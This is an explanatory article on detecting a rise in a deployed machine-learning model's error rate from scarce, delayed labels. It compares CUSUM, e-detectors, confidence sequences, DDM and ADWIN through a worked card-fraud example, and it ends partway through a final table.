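# Detecting a change in a deployed model's error rate when few true labels arrive

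## The monitoring problem: an error rate seen through a few labels

Banks, hospitals and online shops use machine-learning models for many routine judgements. These models are programs that learn from past examples to make a prediction for each new case. Every model makes some errors, and its owners accept a certain error rate when they deploy it. Monitoring the error rate means detecting when a model in use starts to err more often. The statistical methods for this task are called sequential change detection and date back to factory quality control in the 1920s. The task is hard for a deployed model because the error rate can't be measured without someone establishing the right answers, which isn't done for most cases.

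A single wrong answer does not show that a model has got worse. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that passes 5% of its calls to a human on average and should hardly ever pass on more than 10%. No single hand-over is a fault, but a change in the kind of incoming calls can push the share well past 10%. Practitioners still find this kind of fault hard to catch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review for the US standards agency NIST, lists several related problems as unsolved, including missing ground truth, detecting drift, and choosing a baseline and how large a deviation from it should trigger action.

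In card-fraud screening, a model scores each payment, and the bank approves it, blocks it or sends it to an analyst. The ground-truth label, meaning the correct answer for one case, comes later, from an investigation, a customer's dispute or a chargeback. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts a day, and investigators check and label the payments behind them. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from a working system in which the operator had blocked 1% of compromised cards an hour after the first fraud, 30% after a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Cardholders report some frauds weeks after the payment.

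Two numbers describe how scarce labels are: the label budget, which is the share of predictions that receive a ground-truth label, and the label delay, which is the time between a prediction and its label. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait a blind period. In fraud detection, labels from alerts are also a biased sample, because investigators check payments the model has already flagged. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) therefore relies on random audits, in which every payment has a known chance of being checked.

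As a running example, suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions a day. An auditor draws 10 of them at random, a label budget of 1%, and learns the correct answers the same day. The model gets 10% of its predictions wrong for a long time, then 20% from one day to the next. These are round numbers, not typical figures for card fraud. The error stream is the series with a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one, and the auditor sees one entry in a hundred. The change-point is when the stream's distribution changes. Real declines are often gradual, but the example uses a sudden change so that the detection delay has a definite start.

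A day's ten labels contain one error on average before the change and two after it. Random variation can easily hide this difference on a single day. The auditor finds two or more errors on 26% of days before the change, and finds one or none on 38% of days after it.

### Three questions about one error rate

"Has the model got worse?" can mean at least three things: whether its error rate has changed at all, whether the rate is now above a tolerated level, or whether the average rate since launch has passed that level.

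Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, distinguish detecting any change from detecting a departure from a known acceptable range. A monitor that detects any change doesn't need a tolerated error rate, but it has to estimate the old error rate from the stream, and it will react to improvements and to increases too small to matter. Setting a tolerated error rate removes those alarms, but someone has to choose it.

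The running risk is the model's average expected loss since launch. If rᵢ is the expected loss at step i, the running risk after t steps is (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ)/t. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether this average ever exceeds the error rate measured before launch by more than a set tolerance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor the same average. The running risk is appealing because it remains meaningful however the error rate drifts.

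The three questions can have different answers on the same day. Suppose the tolerated level is 15%.

| History of the error rate | Changed at all? | Above 15% now? | Average since launch above 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for 100 days, then 12% | yes | no | no |
| 10% for 100 days, then 20%; today is day 150 | yes | yes | no (13.3%) |
| 10% for 100 days, then 20%; today is day 250 | yes | yes | yes (16%) |
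| 20% for 30 days, then 10%; today is day 50 | yes | no | yes (16%) |

If the error rate rises from 10% to 20% after 100 days, the running risk takes another 100 days to reach 15%. If the rise comes after a year, it takes another year. More labels would not shorten this lag, because it comes from averaging over the whole period since launch. Running risk therefore suits an owner who must account for the total harm since launch, but it is a poor way to detect a sudden decline in a model with a long good record. In the running example, the question is whether the current error rate has risen from 10% to 20%.

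### Covariate shift and concept shift

Suppose the model in the running example errs on 5% of domestic payments and 30% of foreign ones, and one payment in five is foreign. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30* = 10%. In the holiday season, the foreign share rises to 60% and the error rate rises to 20%, even though a payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as before. This is called covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and correct labels does not.

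Suppose instead that the foreign share stays at one in five, but fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary domestic purchases. Some payments that look like those the model rightly approved last month are now made with stolen cards. The domestic error rate rises from 5% to 17.5%, and the overall rate is again 20%. This is concept shift, because the right answer for a given input has changed. Solozobov notes that fraudsters do adapt this way, keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments. Someone who monitors only the inputs would notice the holiday change in the foreign share but would miss this one.

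Many input changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Some distortions left its error rate within the tolerance. Only shifting the digit's position consistently did damage, though to a human eye this was arguably the mildest distortion. An alarm for every input change would therefore lead people to investigate many harmless ones, and it is hard to tell which are harmless by looking at the inputs. Tracking the model's errors measures the harm directly, whatever its cause, but requires true labels.

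### Detection delay and false alarms

Detection delay is the time from the change-point to the alarm, measured in labels, predictions or days. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, average it over the runs with no alarm before the change. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) uses a stricter convention, taking that average at the change-point where it is largest.

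Detecting a change sooner means accepting more false alarms, which are alarms raised when nothing has changed. In the running example, a crude rule would raise an alarm on any day with three or more errors among the ten labels. It would detect the doubled error rate in about three days on average, but would also raise a false alarm every two weeks. Raising the threshold to five errors would space the false alarms about 600 days apart but lengthen the delay to a month. Better detectors improve on these figures, but all of them must still trade delay against false alarms.

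The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. The running example allows one false alarm per 1,000 days, so its average run length must be at least 1,000 days, or 10,000 labels.

That requirement is weaker than it may sound. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, considers a monitor with the same small, independent chance of a false alarm at each step. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per day, the average run length is 1,000 days, yet the probability of a false alarm is 31% within a year and 97% within ten years, and a false alarm is eventually certain. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) notes that a requirement on the average alone also allows false alarms to cluster at the start. For example, a monitor that raises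 a false alarm on day 1 with probability one half, and otherwise on day 1,999, also has an average run length of 1,000 days, but it would be undesirable. Some detectors limit the probability of early false alarms. For Saha and Ramdas's detectors, the probability of a false alarm in the first m steps is at most m divided by the guaranteed average run length. With one step per day and a guarantee of 1,000 days, that is at most 3% for the first 30 days.

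A stricter requirement is to cap the probability of any false alarm during the model's life, for example at 5%. Zhang and colleagues impose such a cap because an alarm in their setting may lead to retraining or replacing the model. A compromise is to cap the probability over a fixed period, such as one year.

Capping the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime at 5% delays detection, and the delay grows with the age of the monitor. Shekhar and Ramdas show that a monitor can meet this cap by starting a new test at every observation and giving the n-th test a share of the 5% proportional to 1/n², so that all the shares add up to 5%. The test that starts at label 10,000 can then have a false-alarm probability of only about three in ten billion, so it needs far stronger evidence than the early tests did. For most methods, the delay grows with the logarithm of the change-point.

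When the monitor looks for any change at all, a cap on the lifetime probability of a false alarm makes the expected delay infinite. Saha and Ramdas argue that a stream with a 20% error rate from the start contains no change, so the monitor must stay silent on it forever with probability at least 95%. A stream that moved from 10% to 20% after finitely many labels looks the same from then on, so there is some chance that the alarm never comes, which makes the average delay infinite. For a model that stays in service for years and whose owners can tolerate an occasional needless check, the average run length is the more practical requirement, and the running example uses it.

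### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

An auditor who checks the labels every day needs a measure of evidence that stays valid under repeated checks. Ordinary statistical intervals lose their guarantee when used this way. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a series of zeros and ones with a known mean and computed a textbook lower bound that should exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it after each new observation, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

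Much recent work addresses this problem by treating the test as a bet. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim being tested, called the null hypothesis. Here the claim is that the error rate is still 10%. Before each label arrives, the gambler buys tickets for one unit each. The rules allow only tickets whose expected payoff is at most one unit if the claim is true, so in that case the gambler cannot expect to gain.

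Against 10% and in favour of 20%, the best ticket pays the ratio of the two probabilities for whatever happens. A wrong prediction pays 0.20/0.10 = 2, and a right one pays 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. At an error rate of 10% the expected payoff is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the ticket is fair. The gambler reinvests everything each time. Let the next three labels show a right prediction, then a wrong one, then another wrong one:

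- after the right prediction, 1 × 0.89 = 0.89
- after the wrong one, 0.89 × 2 = 1.78
- after the other wrong one, 1.78 × 2 = 3.56

The wealth of 3.56 is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds. A large e-value is therefore evidence against that hypothesis. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. If the probability were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 20 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in this game when nothing has changed. The current wealth of 3.56 is still far from 20.

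With the ticket above, the gambler's wealth tends to grow only if the true error rate is above about 14.5%. At 12%, the gambler still goes broke even though the model is worse than before. Ramdas and colleagues describe the standard hedge, which is to split the starting money across bets on many possible error rates.

The same game yields a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a stated probability. One gambler bets against each possible error rate, and the interval at any moment contains the rates whose gambler has not yet reached 20. The gambler who bets against the true rate reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so the true rate stays inside all the intervals with probability at least 95%. This version assumes a constant rate. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different construction that tracks the running risk. They raise an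 alarm once the lower limit for the deployed model exceeds the upper limit for its error rate before launch plus the tolerance. Uncertainty about the rate before launch therefore raises the threshold for an alarm. In their simulations, 1,000 labelled cases from before launch left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, added to a tolerance of 5.

A bet that has run since launch is slow to detect a late decline in the model. While the error rate stays at 10%, the gambler's wealth shrinks with most labels, and after 100 days of the running example it is typically about one ten-quadrillionth of a unit. Errors after the change-point would first have to make up that loss. Change detectors therefore keep starting new bets. Song warns that the cap on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which holds for a single bet, does not automatically hold for the sum or maximum of many restarted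 bets. A suitable threshold can still guarantee a minimum average run length.

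## Detectors that use only the labelled errors

A labelled-only detector uses only the labelled part of the error stream, which in the running example is ten values a day, each zero or one. These detectors differ mainly in how they stop old successes from hiding new errors and in how much the auditor must know about the error rate beforehand.

### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954 for industrial inspection. The auditor stores one number, the score, which starts at zero. Each label adds the logarithm of the ticket's payoff to the score. A wrong prediction adds ln 2 = 0.693, and a right one adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118. If the score would fall below zero, the auditor sets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a fixed threshold.

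Here are ten labels worked by hand:

| Label | Prediction | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | −0.118 | 0 (floor) |
| 2 | right | −0.118 | 0 (floor) |
| 3 | wrong | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4 | right | −0.118 | 0.575 |
| 5 | right | −0.118 | 0.458 |
| 6 | right | −0.118 | 0.340 |
| 7 | wrong | +0.693 | 1.033 |
| 8 | wrong | +0.693 | 1.726 |
| 9 | right | −0.118 | 1.608 |
| 10 | wrong | +0.693 | 2.301 |

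Each wrong prediction raises the score by 0.693, and almost six right predictions are needed to cancel it. At an error rate of 10%, the score falls by 0.037 per label on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it rises by 0.044 per label on average. This rise is small compared with the jump from a single error, so ten labels provide little evidence of whether the error rate has changed.

In betting terms, the floor means that a gambler who has less than the starting unit gives up and begins again with a fresh unit. The score is therefore the logarithm of the wealth from the most successful of all the bets that could have started at an earlier label. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) gives the same rule without logarithms as Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1), where Lₙ is the payoff of the ticket on label n. Because the score cannot fall below zero, however long the model does well,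 the years before the change-point leave no deficit for later errors to make up.

A standard approximation gives a threshold of about 5.7 for an average run length of 10,000 labels. With that threshold, the alarm sounds about 110 labels, or 11 days, after the error rate doubles if the score is zero at the change-point, which is the worst case. The rule of five errors in one day took a month and raised more false alarms. When the auditor knows both error rates, no other procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay, so a faster alarm would require more labels or more false alarms.

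The condition that both error rates are known is hard to meet. If the model's long-run error rate was really 12% but the auditor estimated it at 10% from a small test before launch, the same CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 1,700 labels, or roughly twice a year. A wrong guess about the new rate can delay detection. If the error rate rises only to 14%, the score still drifts downwards, and the alarm comes hardly any sooner than a chance run of errors would trigger it.

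### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues extend the idea to cases where the exact distribution of the errors can't be specified. They use e-processes, which track a gambler's wealth. As long as the null hypothesis holds, the expected value of that wealth is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops. Their detector starts a new e-process at every label and adds up the wealth from all of them.

The auditor still needs to store only one number, the sum of all the bets. When a label arrives, a new gambler joins with one unit, and then the whole sum is multiplied by the payoff: Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1). For the ten labels in the table, the best single bet started at the third label and is worth 10.0, while all ten bets together are worth 58. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches 1/α, which is 10,000 in the running example.

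The threshold guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. After n labels, n gamblers have each brought in one unit. If nothing has changed, none of them can expect to gain, so the expected total wealth at the alarm is at most the expected number of labels up to then. The detector raises the alarm only when the total wealth reaches 1/α, so the expected number of labels up to the alarm is also at least 1/α.

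The most successful bet can never be worth more than the sum, so the same threshold is also valid for CUSUM, but it is much too strict. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with bets that never win or lose. The sum of these bets after n labels is n, so it reaches 10,000 at label 10,000, while their maximum stays at 1. In the running example, CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 (9.21 in logarithms) has an average run length of about 345,000 labels, or 95 years, and takes 19 days to detect the doubled error rate. The sum with the same threshold has an average run length of about 12,000 labels and takes 13 days. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum whenever the auditor cannot work out an exact threshold for CUSUM.

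The sum's guarantee holds as long as the chance of an error on the next label, given everything seen so far, never exceeds 10%, because a ticket that is fair at 10% loses money on average at any lower rate. Within that limit, the model may err on 4% of cases on weekdays and 9% at weekends, and one error may make another more likely. This matters because a deployed model's error rate is rarely constant, even in good times. The guarantee fails if the normal rate is really 12%, so an auditor who is unsure of the rate should put the upper end of the plausible range into the ticket and accept a longer delay in detecting a change.

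The auditor does not have to specify the new error rate in advance. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the auditor can keep one sum each for new rates of 15%, 20% and 40% and raise the alarm when their average reaches 10,000. If the true new rate is 20%, the alarm is raised by the time the sum for 20% reaches 30,000. Reaching 30,000 instead of 10,000 takes about 25 more labels, or two and a half days. However, the detector also responds to a rise to 14%, because the terms in the sum for 15% tend to grow at any error rate above about 12.4%.

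The method also works for losses other than right and wrong, provided they have known bounds. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this on the point differences in games of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the average had been −1 or lower, and they looked for a rise above +1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned. This shows that the method can be used on untidy data, but a single case with a well-known cause is little evidence of how quickly it detects changes.

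### When the old error rate is unknown

Some owners have no reliable figure for the old error rate, perhaps because they tested the model on data unlike what it now receives. Shekhar and Ramdas give a detector for this case that needs only confidence sequences. The auditor starts a new confidence sequence at each new label, using that label and all later ones, and keeps all the sequences running. If the error rate has never changed, it should lie in every interval, so the alarm goes off when no single value lies in all of them.

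Suppose the intervals that started in the first months have narrowed to between 8% and 12%, and one that started last month now runs from 13% to 29%. No constant error rate fits both, so either the rate has changed or one of the intervals is wrong. The probability that a given sequence of intervals ever excludes the true rate is at most α. The average run length is again at least 1/α. The proof gives each sequence a value of 0 until its interval excludes the true rate and 1/α from then on, so the expected value is at most 1. A false alarm requires at least one interval to have excluded the true rate, so it cannot come before the sum of these values reaches 1/α.

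The delay depends on how soon two confidence sequences, one starting at launch and one at the change-point, both become narrow enough to separate the old and new error rates. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the average delay is at most about three times the number of labels this takes, provided the sequence from launch has not already excluded the old rate. In the running example α is 1/10,000, so each sequence needs 99.99% confidence. Even an ordinary interval at that level, valid at only one fixed time, needs about 240 labels to narrow to 10 points either side of 20%. A confidence sequence is wider, so a delay of a month or more is realistic, compared with 11 days for a CUSUM with both rates known.

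In an earlier design, from *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023), the auditor keeps one ordinary confidence sequence from launch and, at every label, computes a new one from the labels in reverse order. The alarm goes off when the two do not overlap. Because the new sequence starts with the latest labels, old successes cannot dilute them. In one of the paper's simulated runs, the mean of a bell-shaped variable rose by 0.4 standard deviations at observation 800, and the alarm went off at observation 1,264.

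The backward design has two drawbacks that the newer one removes. It guarantees an average run length of only 1/(2α) − 3/2, about 5,000 labels in the running example instead of 10,000. It also requires independent labels, because when one error makes the next more likely, a sequence that is valid forward in time may not be valid in reverse. Both designs have the same delay guarantees. The backward design does give a rough estimate of when the change happened, which is the point where the two sequences are furthest apart. Shekhar and Ramdas report that this estimate worked well in simulations but prove nothing about it.

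In July 2026 Saha and Ramdas applied e-detectors to the same problem. For every possible constant error rate, such as 8%, 9% or 10%, their detector computes the sum of restarted bets against that rate. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these sums reaches the threshold. An alarm therefore means that the data are strong evidence against every constant rate. Users don't have to specify the old or the new rate, and a fall in the error rate also triggers an alarm.

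This detector was faster than repeated confidence sequences in a simulation with bell-shaped data, a change after 500 observations and a guaranteed average run length of 1,000. When the mean rose by one standard deviation, it detected the change after 17.3 observations on average, compared with 28.5 for the repeated sequences. When the mean rose by two, the figures were 5.2 and 6.3. The advantage was larger for the smaller change, which is harder to detect. However, this detector needs more computation, because the auditor has to update a separate bet for every past starting point instead of a single number.

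Not knowing the old rate also delays detection, even after a long record. Saha and Ramdas simulated a sequence of zeros and ones in which the rate of ones rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, and used a detection threshold of 100,000. The theoretical benchmark for the delay, which applies to very high thresholds and very long records, is 132 observations. The median delay was 314 observations, although this was for a simplified and conservative version of the detector. Detection is slower because a constant rate slightly above 30% fits the whole record fairly well for some time after the change.

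A detector may never catch a change that happens very early. Saha and Ramdas prove an upper limit on the chance of detection for any detector that assumes neither the error rate before the change nor the rate after it, and that caps the lifetime probability of a false alarm. In the running example, with a cap of 5%, the probability that a rise from 10% to 20% after the first 20 labels ever triggers an alarm is at most 48%. Twenty labels are too few to establish that the error rate was ever 10%. An owner who expects trouble soon after launch should therefore measure the error rate carefully before launch.

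### Monitoring the average since launch

The monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit for the running risk exceeds U + ε, where U is the upper confidence limit for the error rate before launch and ε is the tolerated rise. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which is usually split equally between the limits from before and after launch. The labels may arrive late or in batches. The owner can also replace U + ε with a fixed error rate, such as 20%, or a multiple of the original error rate, such as 1.5 times.

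A short calculation gives the lag that comes from averaging since launch. Let the model run for T days at its original error rate r, and let the rate then rise by D. After n more days, the average since launch is

(T·r + n·(r + D)) / (T + n) = r + n·D / (T + n).

This passes r + ε when n·D > ε·(T + n), which means n > ε·T / (D − ε). The delay is proportional to the length of the good record. If D is no larger than ε, the alarm condition never becomes true. For a model with a good first year at 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the average needs the following time to pass 15%:

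| Error rate after the change | Days until the average passes 15% |
|---|---|
| 16% | 1,825 |
| 20% | 365 |
| 30% | 122 |
| 50% | 53 |
| 100% | 22 |

A model that suddenly got every case wrong would run for three weeks before its average became unacceptable. CUSUM with a threshold of 5.7 would raise an alarm after nine wrong labels in a row, which would arrive in less than a day.

These figures assume that the auditor knows every error rate exactly, so the real delay is longer. Allowing a margin of 2.5 points for uncertainty in the error rate before launch, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, would raise the effective tolerance from 5 points to 7.5. The doubled error rate would then take three years to push the average past that tolerance. Using the lower limit for the running risk delays detection further. The same arithmetic applies to the newer monitor by Zhang and colleagues.

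The published experiments barely test this problem. In most of them, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed the model shifted data from the first test case onwards, so T was zero. In one simulation, the data drifted during the test, with the share of one class rising from 25% to 85% by 10 percentage points every 200 cases. The monitor consistently detected the harm, but a few hundred good cases are too few to mask much of a later rise in errors.

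Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution based on a 1971 result by the statistician Gary Lorden. The auditor starts a separate test at every label and raises the alarm when any of them does. The test that starts at the change-point averages only the errors after the change, so the earlier, lower error rate doesn't dilute it. This construction replaces the cap of δ on the lifetime probability of a false alarm with a guarantee that the average run length, the expected number of labels before a false alarm, is at least 1/δ. A δ of 5%, which is reasonable for a single test, then guarantees an average of only 20 labels, or two days, between false alarms. The running example would need a δ of 1/10,000. Shekhar and Ramdas's repeated confidence sequences generalise the same construction.

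### DDM and ADWIN

Researchers studying models that learn continuously from data streams developed their own detectors in the 2000s, including the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. From the n labels received since its last alarm, DDM computes the error rate p and its standard deviation, σ = √(p(1 − p)/n). It saves the values of p and σ from the point when p + σ was lowest, as p_min and σ_min. It issues a warning when p + σ reaches p_min + 2σ_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3σ_min.

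DDM averages over the whole period since its last alarm, so a long good record also slows its detection. The delay grows less than the running-risk monitor's because σ shrinks as labels accumulate. In the running example, DDM would typically take about 24 days to detect a doubled error rate that began on day 100, and about 40 days if it began after a year. DDM's limits come from tests meant for a single look at the data, so they don't guarantee any particular average run length. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes two successors. RDDM discards old labels after a long stable period. EDDM tracks the distance between consecutive errors, which helps it detect gradual changes but makes it more prone to false alarms from noise.

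ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", followed in 2007 and deals with old labels more directly. It stores a window of recent errors. After every label, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at different points and compares the two error rates for each split. If the rates differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN signals a change and drops the older part. While nothing changes, the window grows and the comparison becomes more precise. The threshold is √(ln(4W/δ) / (2m)), where W is the length of the window, δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, with n₀ and n₁ the lengths of the two parts.

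ADWIN doesn't require the old error rate as an input, but its threshold is conservative. To guarantee an average run length of 10,000 labels, δ has to be about 1/20,000. After a good year in the running example, a gap of 10 percentage points would exceed the threshold only once the newer part of the window held about 1,360 labels, which takes four and a half months. Much of this delay comes from the inequality behind the formula, which allows for the largest variance that zeros and ones can have. The variance is largest at an error rate of 50% and much smaller at 10% or 20%. Versions that use the observed variance need fewer labels.

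Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 detectors in June 2026, including ADWIN, RDDM and EDDM but not the original DDM. They used six artificial streams, each with 40,000 cases and three changes, and two real streams, on electricity prices and network traffic. After each alarm, the classifier retrained on recent cases. The score was the classifier's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With decision trees as the classifier, all six window-based detectors, including ADWIN, scored 0.68 overall. Methods that combine many classifiers and keep replacing the weak ones did better, and the best reached 0.83.

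This comparison helps someone who wants a model that adapts itself, but it does not measure detection delay or false alarms. Its score depends on the quality of both the alarm and the retraining. On the electricity stream, nearly all the single detectors scored exactly 0.75 with each of the two classifiers tested. Every case in these streams has a label, so we can learn little from the results about how the detectors perform when only 1% of cases can be labelled.

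### Testing for a change large enough to matter

*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) avoids alarms for trivial changes by testing only for relevant deviations. The owner sets a baseline and a tolerance Δ, and the alarm goes off only when the current quality is more than Δ away from the baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas use the same kind of tolerance, but Heinrichs applies it to the model's current quality instead of its average since launch, so a good first year does not dilute a later decline.

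The auditor stores the past quality measurements and fits a straight line to those near the present, with more weight on the nearest ones. A correction then reduces the bias of this estimate. The alarm rule has the form

|estimate − baseline| > Δ + c·s/√N,

where N is the number of measurements in the local window and s is their standard deviation, adjusted for the fact that neighbouring errors may be related. The factor c grows slowly with the length of the monitoring period, which has to be fixed in advance. It accounts for the many occasions on which the estimate could stray by chance.

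The rule keeps the probability of any false alarm during the monitoring period to a chosen level, such as 5%, but this guarantee holds only as the number of measurements per period becomes very large. The e-detectors and confidence sequences above don't need this condition. The theory also assumes that quality changes smoothly, without sudden jumps, although Heinrichs reports that the method still worked with jumps in experiments. The test also responds to improvements, which he defends by arguing that an unexplained improvement is worth investigating too.

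Scarce labels are a particular problem for this test. At ten labels a day, a 30-day window holds 300 labels, which gives an error rate of 20% a standard error of 2.3 points. The margin c·s/√N is several times as large. With a tolerance of 5 points, a rise from 10% to 20% leaves only 5 points for that margin, so a month of labels would usually not be enough. A longer window narrows the margin but takes longer to fill with labels from after the change. The owner can shorten the wait by accepting a smaller tolerance, but the test will then also raise alarms for changes that may not justify retraining.

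## How the number of labels limits detection speed

A detector cannot find a change until the labels contain enough evidence of it. In the running example, even a CUSUM set with the correct error rates for before and after the change needs about 110 labels, or 11 days, to detect it. A general formula relates the minimum delay to the size of the change and how often false alarms are allowed.

### The information in one label

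The usual measure of the evidence in one label is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the betting game, it is the average logarithm of the ticket's payoff after the change. If the error rate moves from p to q, it equals

D = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For a rise from 10% to 20%, D = 0.2 × 0.6931 − 0.8 × 0.1178 = 0.0444 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). D is also the average amount by which each label raises the CUSUM score after the change.

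The information each label gives about a change is roughly proportional to the square of the rise in the error rate. A rise from 10% to 15% gives 0.0122 nats per label, while a rise from 10% to 12% gives only 0.0021.

In February 2026 Ashwin Ram and Aaditya Ramdas proved a lower bound on the delay in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*. If a detector has an average run length of at least γ labels, its delay is at least about

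ln γ / D

labels when γ is very large. The bound applies to every detector that uses only the labels, whatever its design. It also covers an auditor who knows only a range for the old error rate. D is then the smallest divergence between the new distribution and any distribution in that range. If the old rate could be anything up to 12%, a new rate of 20% gives 0.0259 nats per label instead of 0.0444, and the formula gives 355 labels instead of 207.

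### Why the bound holds

The proof divides the stream of labels into blocks of f labels each, with f slightly smaller than ln γ / D. If no change occurs, at least one block has a false alarm probability of at most f/γ, given that no alarm came earlier. If the probability were higher in every block, the average run length before a false alarm would be less than γ.

Now suppose the change begins at the first label of that block. Any sequence of right and wrong predictions can occur at either a 10% or a 20% error rate, but with different probabilities. The probability at 20% divided by the probability at 10% is the wealth of a gambler who starts betting at the change-point. When the error rate changes, the probability that a given sequence occurs and leads to an alarm is multiplied by the same ratio.

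Over f labels, the wealth typically grows to e^(f·D), which is less than γ because the blocks are short enough. Apart from rare runs in which the wealth grows unusually fast, the chance of an alarm within the block is therefore at most about (f/γ)·e^(f·D). This bound goes to zero as γ increases, so the alarm almost never comes within the block and the delay is at least f labels.

Ram and Ramdas also construct a detector that attains the bound in the limit. It works for any loss between 0 and 1 and requires only an upper limit m on the old average loss. Like the e-detectors above, it keeps a sum of restarted bets, one sum for each of many stakes λ between 0 and 1. The payoff for a loss of x is 1 + λ(x/m − 1). With m = 10% and λ = 1/9, the payoff is 2 for a wrong prediction and 0.89 for a right one, as in the running example. The detector raises the alarm when a weighted average of these sums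 reaches γ. As with an average of several e-detectors, the auditor doesn't have to guess the new rate. The weighting requires a fixed number of extra labels, which is negligible when γ is very large.

### From the formula to days

The table applies the formula with an average run length of 1,000 days. That is 10,000 labels if the auditor checks ten predictions a day, and 1,000,000 if someone checks all 1,000. The last column gives the delay of a CUSUM set up with both rates known, calculated with the approximation that gave 110 labels earlier.

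| Change in error rate | Labels per day | Nats per label | ln γ / D | CUSUM with both rates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.0444 | 207 labels, 21 days | 110 labels, 11 days |
| 10% to 20% | 1,000 | 0.0444 | 311 labels, 0.31 days | 214 labels, 0.21 days |
| 10% to 15% | 10 | 0.0122 | 753 labels, 75 days | 307 labels, 31 days |
| 10% to 12% | 10 | 0.0021 | 4,380 labels, 438 days | 1,060 labels, 106 days |

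In every row, the CUSUM detects the change faster than the formula's minimum delay. This is possible because the bound holds only in the limit of very large γ, and the formula is a first-order approximation. At γ = 10,000, the terms it leaves out are still large. With a block of 200 labels, for example, f/γ is 2% and e^(f·D) is about 7,000, so their product is far above 1 and doesn't rule out an early alarm.

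The formula overestimates the detection delay, mainly because it treats every label as a separate chance of a false alarm. The CUSUM score changes little from one label to the next, so 10,000 labels contain only about 370 effectively separate chances for a doubling of the error rate to 20%, and about 20 for a rise to 12%. With fewer separate chances, the threshold can be lower, which shortens the delay. The formula's estimate is therefore nearly twice the actual delay for the rise to 20% and four times for the rise to 12%. Computing or simulating the delay of a particular detector gives a more realistic number of days.

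The formula is more reliable for comparisons. Allowing only a tenth as many false alarms adds ln 10 / 0.0444 = 52 labels, or about five days, to the predicted delay, and the CUSUM's delay increases by almost exactly the same amount. Doubling the label budget to 20 a day reduces the CUSUM's delay from 11 days to a little over six. Small rises still take a long time to detect. With ten labels a day, even the fastest detector takes three and a half months to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, and the model makes about 2,100 extra errors in that time.

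### When the original error rate is unknown

These figures assume that the auditor knows the old error rate. If the old rate could be anything, it could already have been 20%, so the smallest divergence between the new distribution and a possible old one is zero, and the formula gives no finite delay. Saha and Ramdas point out that the classical lower bounds do not apply directly to this problem, but they prove that the delay is still about ln γ / D if the change comes after many more than ln γ labels.

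Another first-order calculation shows roughly how late the change must come in the running example. The detector needs strong evidence against every constant rate, including the one that best fits the whole record. The table shows how many labels after the change are needed for the evidence against that best-fitting rate to reach ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats, assuming that exactly 10% of the labels before the change and 20% of those after it show errors.

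| Labels before the change | Labels needed after it |
|---|---|
| 200 (20 days) | never enough |
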